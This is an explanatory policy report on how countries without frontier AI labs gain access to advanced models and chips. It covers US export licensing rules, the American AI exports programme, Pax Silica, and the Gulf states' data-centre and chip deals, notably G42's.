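# How middle powers obtain frontier AI through partnerships with the United States and China

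## What a country without a frontier lab must get from abroad

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nearly all the companies that train them, known as frontier labs, are American or Chinese, and most of the computing power (compute) the models run on is also in those two countries. A government elsewhere that wants frontier AI for its hospitals, tax offices or cyber defence has to get at least part of it from abroad, on terms that a foreign company sets and a foreign government can change.

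The United Arab Emirates has a partnership with Microsoft, Saudi Arabia has founded a state-backed AI company called HUMAIN, and India has committed about $1.1 billion to a national programme of computing infrastructure and multilingual models. Many governments with such plans call their aim "sovereign AI", a loose term for control over some of the chips, data, models or rules that a country's AI depends on. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats this control as a matter of degree and argues that no state has it completely, since even the United States depends on foreign minerals and factories for its chips.

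### Which countries count as middle powers

International-relations scholars disagree about what a middle power is, and writers on AI have mostly used the term for the advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly. Under its definition, an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate companies as they create models, but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some say over how companies deploy them. A country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in a 2025 California law.

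Schwab and colleagues applied this test as of 30 July 2026, using published estimates of training compute. Their twenty jurisdictions are the European Union, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas.

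The label fits poorly at both ends of that list. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which train and release their own general-purpose models. Both countries qualify only because their estimated training compute falls below the threshold, so one large training run could take either off the list. Britain belongs there only if Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, counts as American because its owner is. Kenya and Nigeria are hardly "powers" on the usual measures. On a composite score of economic weight, defence, computing infrastructure and diplomacy, Kenya came last of the twenty with 3.42, against 8.15 for France. Schwab and colleagues included Kenya and Nigeria because the two countries are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are missing, though they fit the definition about as well as the Emirates do.

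### Training a model and running one

A lab trains a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until its predictions are good. These numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model by loading the weights onto chips and processing users' requests, which is called inference.

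Both jobs need the same kind of chip, a processor built to do vast numbers of calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how few companies are involved in making these chips. The American firm Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading chips, whoever designed them. Three firms, two of them South Korean, make most of the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. So some middle powers supply things the United States cannot do without, even though none of them hosts a frontier lab.

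The chips need electricity, around 1,000 watts each under full load, and a building that can power and cool them. The country also needs engineers. Singh and Sengupta stress the work that begins after a model goes into service, when staff have to monitor it, correct it and decide which updates to accept. Without such staff, a country that starts with a model under its own control can become dependent again through the updates.

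Almost no one can afford to train frontier models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), although that sum includes the cost of serving customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. It concludes that small and middle powers can realistically control where and how models run, but cannot keep pace in training them.

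### What a public service would need

Running a model costs far less. Suppose a million people a day use a public advice service and each asks ten questions. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens in (the question plus any accompanying instructions and documents) and 1,000 tokens out. It estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 could produce about 400,000 output tokens a second. This is about a third below the paper's theoretical figure because the estimate is calibrated against 111 benchmark runs.

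Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens make 10 billion output tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second on average. If the busiest hour runs at three times the average, the service must produce about 350,000 tokens a second, and one rack is enough. A spare rack brings the total to 144 chips. At 1,000 watts per chip, and assuming that cooling and other equipment double the power needed, the service draws about 0.3 megawatts.

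Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the typical cost of a one-gigawatt data centre as $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, or $38 million and $0.9 million per megawatt. The service would therefore cost about $11 million to build. Spread over four years, with running costs added, that comes to roughly $3 million a year. As a rough check, Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's newer GB300 at 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of an older chip, or something like $40,000 in today's money. At that price, 144 chips cost just under $6 million, about half the cost of building the service.

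The result depends heavily on how people use the service, so the table adds two more demanding cases. In the first, the same users attach very long files, 128,000 tokens per question, which cuts output per rack about fortyfold on Epoch AI's figures. In the second, 100,000 officials use AI agents as intensively as Meta's staff do. Epoch AI estimates that use at around a million output tokens per person per day, with 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens.

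| | Citizens, short questions | Citizens, long files | Officials with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Output tokens a day | 10 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Chips, with one spare rack | 144 | about 2,600 | about 2,200 |
| Megawatts | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cost to build | $11 million | $200 million | $160 million |
| Cost per year | $3 million | $54 million | $45 million |

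These figures are minimums. A small site costs more per megawatt than a gigawatt campus, and twenty engineers at $150,000 each would double the yearly bill in the first column. Stronger models are also larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with about one trillion for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6.

The age of the chips matters even more. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks produce up to 80 times as much output per megawatt as its older H200 chips when running Kimi K3. That is the manufacturer's best case, but it suggests how expensive it could be for a country to be allowed to buy only the older chips.

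### Where the chips and the models are

A few thousand chips is a tiny order by world standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The difficulty for a middle power is that so few control so much of the supply.

The newest national shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its figures of 27 October 2026 put 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of those chips are weaker models. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).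 The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its other shares match the original.

Older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China still circulate. They also come from Epoch AI, but they date from May 2025 and measure each country's share of the performance of the large computing clusters identified for the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The drop from 15% to 10% is therefore not evidence of a Chinese decline. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gives a narrower gap, with the United States at 46% and China at 21%. Wu's figures are for computing capacity in general, apparently a broader category than AI chips, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

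Counting compute by location also understates American control. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. The compute used to train frontier models is even more concentrated. The United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026, according to Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data.

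### Four routes to access

A government can buy chips, host a foreign company's data centre, rent access over the internet, or run a model whose weights the developer has published (an open-weight model). Most governments combine several of these.

| Route | Who holds the chips | Who holds the weights | Whose law applies | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | The buyer | The buyer, for any model it is free to copy | The buyer's, plus the exporter's licence conditions | Nobody at once; the seller or its government can stop later deliveries |
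| Hosting a foreign data centre | The foreign company, on the host's territory | Usually the foreign company | The host's for the site, the home country's for the company | The company, its home government or the host |
| Renting cloud or API access | The supplier, often abroad | The supplier, unless the customer brings its own model | Chiefly the supplier's home law, plus local rules on the service | The supplier or its government, within days |
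| Running an open-weight model | Whoever owns the machines | The user | The user's, plus the developer's licence terms | Nobody, for the copy in hand |

Buying chips gives a country the most secure access to computing power, because chips in a ministry's own building keep working after a dispute with the supplier. But chips age, and the country has to replace them every few years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Older chips can still run models, but less and less economically. Replacing them with the best American chips can require another export licence, and China offers little alternative. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

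Hosting brings investment and construction, but a data centre on national soil may do nothing for the country's own users. Its owner can sell the capacity to customers anywhere, so a host that wants some of it has to secure a share in the contract. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it operates, and say that neither connection by itself gives a government control. Switzerland, for example, is linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain through its companies but hosts only one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. A host can stop a data centre for everyone, including itself, by cutting the power or refusing a permit, but it cannot make the owner serve it. Rules that keep data inside the country do not guarantee control either, since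 a foreign firm may still manage and read data that never leaves, as Singh and Sengupta point out.

Renting is the quickest way to get access to frontier AI, but that access is also the easiest to lose. A customer that rents chips from a cloud company can load a model it chooses and keep a copy elsewhere, so it loses only the machines if the contract ends. A customer with API access (an API is an interface through which one program calls another) sends requests to a model that stays on the supplier's computers, so it loses the model too if the supplier cuts it off. API access is the usual way to use the strongest closed models, and it can end quickly. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy, because a supplier that stops service to obey the law has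 not failed to perform.

An open-weight model removes that risk for the version a government already holds, but the government gives up some capability. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models on a simulated company network that an attacker must cross in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Epoch AI calculates that $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

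Open weights still need chips to run on. A ministry that runs Kimi K3 on rented American servers can lose access to them overnight. A ministry that runs it on its own Nvidia chips still needs Washington's approval to buy more, and it depends on Moonshot AI to release the next model and on Beijing to allow the release.

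## How American chip licences and export programmes work

Washington usually gives its approval through an export licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues to the seller. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its authority extends to chips that never pass through the United States, because its rule on foreign-made products covers advanced chips whose makers used American design software or machinery. That is nearly all advanced chips, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

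### Classifying the chip

The seller first looks up the chip on the Commerce Control List, which is BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. A chip's place on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips can generally do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying operations per second by the bit length gives about the same score for both.

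Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second gives the same score. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but exporters have to use the lower figures. The H200's score is more than three times the control threshold of 4,800. The newer chips in a GB200 rack score about 40,000 each.

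BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. Without this test, a buyer could get the same computing power by wiring together many small chips that are each under the threshold. The H200 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4.

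### From application to licence

Whether a chip on the list needs a licence depends on where it is going, who ultimately owns the customer and what the customer will do with it. A hospital in India can buy H200s without a licence, but an Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one.

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies, and the foreign buyer supplies a statement of who will use the chips, where and for what. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to send the application to the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy, which have 30 days to answer. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can in principle reach the president.

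The order allows 90 days for the whole process, not counting time American officials spend checking the buyer or waiting for assurances from the buyer's government. Negotiations over large chip deals are often about those assurances. BIS took an average of 38 days to process applications for all kinds of goods in fiscal year 2023. In 2025, the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN waited about six months after their American deals were announced for approval of their first large orders.

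A licence names the buyer, the goods and the quantity, normally lasts four years, and can carry conditions. The most detailed public example is BIS's January 2026 policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the importer must vet its own customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The conditions therefore restrict what the buyer can do for as long as it has the chips. Buyers in middle powers have accepted similar conditions.

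### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The present system began on 7 October 2022, when BIS started requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, renamed the chip the A800 and went on selling it to China legally.

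A year later BIS replaced the data-link test with the density test. It also extended the requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries that it thought posed a security risk or might pass chips on, as Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* describes. BIS used its existing country groups to select them. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS exempted close partners that also appeared in groups A:5 or A:6.

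The Gulf states were all in D:4, a list of countries meant to stop the spread of missiles, which the United States later also used to control sales of AI chips. Of the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues name, only the Emirates had buyers who needed a licence because of their location. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are not among the twenty, needed one too.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and falls just under the new limits. In April 2025 BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. A buyer that plans around the published thresholds takes a risk, since BIS can change the licensing status of a single product by letter.

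### The AI Diffusion Framework

In the last week of its term, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. This worldwide licensing system sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
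| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states | A cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo | In effect none |

The tier 2 cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H200s, and a government could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, and companies that passed a security review could buy up to about 320,000 chips each under a separate allowance.

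Public services alone would have used very little of the cap, since the advice service for a million citizens described earlier needs only 144 chips. But the drafters set the cap in units of performance, so it would have allowed fewer chips with each new generation. It equals fewer than 20,000 GB200 chips. At the 2,000 watts per chip assumed earlier, including cooling, these would need a data centre of about 40 megawatts, far smaller than the gigawatt campuses that Gulf governments were planning.

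The rule also created an entry, 4E091, that would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Customers in tier 2 could still have used a closed American model over the internet, but they could not have received its weights without a licence.

*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage in deals with other countries. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the rule's tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland better. They thought too much control would shut American companies out of major foreign markets.

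Chip companies and many tier 2 governments objected to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration said the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in tier 2. The administration promised a replacement, but for the next year and a half it mostly made separate deals with individual governments.

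Tier 2 governments lost a known allowance that they could plan around. Under country-by-country deals, a government with money and something Washington wants can get far more than the old cap, but one with neither has no entitlement. Most tier 2 countries, however, went back to needing no licence, so countries like Kenya and Switzerland only benefited from the withdrawal.

The Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement covering Chinese-owned companies outside China into its own worldwide system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

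### The rule in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because a presidential order told agencies to make the change. The term does not imply any particular level of capability. The control on model weights is gone, but the US government can still restrict models in other ways, as it did in June 2026 with an order against two Anthropic models.

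The main change concerns rented chips. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could legally rent them in Malaysia. Under the new rule, the seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

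"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. It takes five GB200 racks to exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, and that the duty can arise later if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use, is exempt.

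BIS also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries whose buyers need a licence, citing a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The table applies the rules to some typical buyers.

| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
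| A ministry in India or Kenya, for its own use | No |
| A ministry in Brazil or Singapore, for its own use | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| An American cloud company building in Brazil or Singapore | No, but the exporter must report |
| A ministry in Kuwait, which is in group D:4 | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned company in any country | Yes |
| A data centre in any country that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes, except for commercial recommender systems |

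The exemption for American companies matters a good deal to Brazil and Singapore, both on the list of twenty middle powers. Singapore's government can rent chips in an American company's data centre in Singapore without anyone applying for a licence, but if it wants to buy the same chips, the seller has to wait for one. The rule thus favours hosting and renting over buying, although buying gives a government the most secure access.

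The five countries could also face penalties if they do not help with enforcement. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system among the possible consequences. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the group after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The rule is not fully settled. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately but is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects companies to contest the threshold and the way data centres are added together, and the law firm itself disputes some of what BIS says about the legality of earlier rentals. Governments that want changes may also have to approach the Treasury and the National Security Council, since the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing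 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies.

### The export programme

While BIS restricts sales, another part of the Commerce Department promotes them. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the department to support exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning packages that contain everything a customer needs to run an AI system. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'*, lists the layers as hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications. Few companies make all of these, so companies apply in groups called consortia.

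The software company Salesforce leads one of them. Its package runs on the company's own cloud system, which uses American infrastructure, and a product called Informatica manages the customer's data. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, run on models made by Salesforce and others. A foreign tax office that bought the package would get a working service and a single lead supplier, but it would depend on that supplier at every layer.

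The department launched the programme in October 2025, but Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion. Companies could submit proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and 78 applications came in. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that David Fogel, the assistant secretary in charge, told a congressional hearing this was probably three times his staff's estimate. Former Commerce officials had told Politico that they expected far more, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). The count is weak evidence of demand because the applicants were sellers.

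On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted only 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one consortium. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from what the department calls a menu. The chosen consortia also get faster licence reviews and priority consideration for federal financing.

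Designation is neither a contract nor a licence, and its value to a buyer depends on the rules above. A Kenyan ministry gains nothing from faster licensing, because its supplier needs no licence. Saving a few weeks could matter to a ministry in Brazil or Kuwait, and cheap federal loans could matter to all three.

A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a particular foreign deal. These groups have to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This suits a government that already has data centres and wants only a model, or one that wants American chips to run its own model. It also avoids the oddity of requiring all five layers, which customers that know what they need seldom want to buy at once.

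Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, accept the strategic logic of the programme but fear that it will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If Microsoft was already going to sell a cloud contract to a rich government, for example, an official label would change nothing, but the sale would still be credited to the programme. They want the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy. The think tank CNAS (2025) had already suggested such an approach, with public money limited to exports that the market would not deliver by itself and concentrated on "swing markets" where companies invest less than American interests would justify.

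The administration says it is in a race with China that it must win. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, has said that the next generation of AI infrastructure should rest on American technology, standards and values. On this view, a subsidy or a visit from an ambassador can secure a contract that would otherwise go to a Chinese company, and waiting to see which deals need help would mean losing some. The selection criteria partly address the criticism. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), officials are supposed to consider whether American government involvement could influence the buyer's decision.

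The first 33 names give some support to Winter-Levy and Tawil's argument. Salesforce says that governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology, and Microsoft and IBM are well known abroad. The test will be whether the consortia win contracts in countries where Chinese suppliers were ahead, and they have had only a few weeks to try.

Staffing may limit the programme more than its design does. The Foreign Commercial Service, which will do the selling, has about 200 people and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Its offices still cover countries with about 95% of world output, so the poorest and smallest countries are the most likely to miss out. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, which Winter-Levy helped write, describes the programme's funding as modest and questions whether the government has the capacity to strike deals in every market.

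*America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American standards by default, and that the choice becomes nearly impossible to reverse. The article counts this in the programme's favour because it benefits the United States, but it is also a reason for buyers to be cautious. The article also notes that companies from allied countries can join the consortia, so a government could ask for a place for its own firms before it signs.

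### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, among countries the United States trusts. It began on 12 December 2025, when Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed a declaration in Washington. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended without signing. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The declaration is not a treaty. Its signatories agree to cooperate on investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce their dependence on suppliers that could use it against them, by which they mainly mean China.

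The initiative has since grown. Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that American officials announced new projects in June 2026 to extend its work on AI. In August the State Department said it was seeking up to $50 million for a system that would certify the origin of chips, minerals and related goods to speed them through customs. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that a trial of the system would involve Panama's ports and customs agencies. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

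Members get regular contact with American officials, a say in projects like these and perhaps faster shipping, but no exemption from export controls. Singapore signed the first declaration, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries whose buyers need a licence. Qatar had been a member for ten months when it signed its own agreement with the Commerce Department in November 2026. That agreement will allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of American chips. The Emirates got its better standing from a separate decision in July 2026, when the department moved it into group A:5 (Yu 2026, *The AI Race Beyond Chips*).

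## Negotiating for chips and data centres: the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The Emirates' move into group A:5 followed more than two years of bargaining, much of it about G42, an Abu Dhabi group that builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI models. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and brother of the president, controls it. G42 could offer capital, land and cheap energy, but it also had Chinese partners, and the US government did not want the best American chips to reach them. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have since made their own deals on different terms.

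### G42 gives up its Chinese partners

G42 had run its data centres partly on Huawei equipment, and its investment fund held shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the chairman of a US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. By February the fund had sold its Chinese shares.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 had first removed its Huawei equipment and moved computing work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, the first of its kind, backed the deal. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. This arrangement spared Washington some of the inspecting, but as G42's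 investor and supplier, Microsoft has little reason to report problems that could stop G42 growing.

Microsoft got American chips for its own data centres in the Emirates, under licences from both the Biden and Trump administrations, while G42 was still waiting for them. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) puts Microsoft's commitment to the country at $15.2 billion. That includes 200 megawatts of new capacity from Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary.

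### A campus for American customers

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help run it. Chambers cites an estimate that data centres in the Emirates used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly 2% of national consumption. A campus drawing five gigawatts all year would use 44 terawatt-hours, or nearly 30% of present national consumption.

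According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is for American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and other cloud providers that win approval. An Emirati ministry that wants to use the campus will therefore usually have to rent from one of these companies, much as a ministry in Kenya would. The two governments also promised stricter checks on customers.

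Press reports at the time put the number of chips at up to 500,000 a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. At the 2,000 watts per chip assumed earlier, the campus would hold 2.5 million current-generation chips, which would take five years to deliver at that rate.

The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts its cost at $30 billion, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) at $37.9 billion. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Epoch AI thinks G42 probably also owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. If so, G42 will own nearly all the physical infrastructure, while OpenAI will keep the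 model weights and decide whom to serve.

It is unclear how much Emirati users will benefit. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said the finished one-gigawatt site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. IEEE ComSoc reported that OpenAI had promised the whole population a free, enhanced version of ChatGPT, but in its own announcement OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* predicts that American customers will use and resell the computing power. Ellison and Semafor could both be right, since OpenAI can also sell to Emirati ministries, but the ministries would then only be renting access to a model.

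No part of Stargate UAE was in service in early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that month that Khazna had finished the first two buildings and begun testing them before customers move in. The buildings will provide 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. The original target was the end of 2026, but in December 2025 G42 hoped to finish in the third quarter, according to Kamel (2025), *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028 if eight more buildings go up about as fast as the first two.

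The other four gigawatts may be built elsewhere. Reuters reported in September 2026 that officials were likely to spread them over several sites after Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

### The first licences

After the campus was announced, G42 still needed American approval to buy chips for it. In autumn 2025 Federico Maccioni of Reuters reported that the two governments had not finalised the deal because American officials worried about Emirati ties to China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300-class chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 megawatts is equivalent to about 100,000 such chips, so the approval covered roughly a third of the chips for the first two buildings.

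G42 made a further concession that winter. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that lets American officials check whether anyone is using G42's computing clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called it unprecedented and suggested that other members of Pax Silica might adopt it. The system addresses a reasonable concern, since Washington cannot otherwise see who logs in to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. But it also lets a foreign government look into the national AI company's computers, which few governments have in mind when they talk about sovereign AI.

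### The July 2026 rule

Companies can normally sell advanced chips to A:5 countries without a licence. But when BIS moved the UAE into this group on 10 July 2026, it kept the licence requirement for all buyers except those listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). To qualify for the exemption, both the recipient of the chips and every end user must be on the list.

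| Buyer in the Emirates | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud subsidiary | Not until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other firms | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |

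The fourth and fifth rows matter because much of the Emirati economy belongs to the state, and a state-owned company does not count as a government agency. The national oil company therefore needs a licence for its own AI servers, but the Ministry of Defence does not. A ministry also cannot pass its exemption on to a contractor it hires to buy and run its machines.

Firms can apply to BIS to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. On paper this is much faster than the 90 days allowed for a disputed licence, and one approval covers all later orders. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that listing does not remove every limit. For example, a seller still needs a licence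 if the buyer has a Chinese parent.

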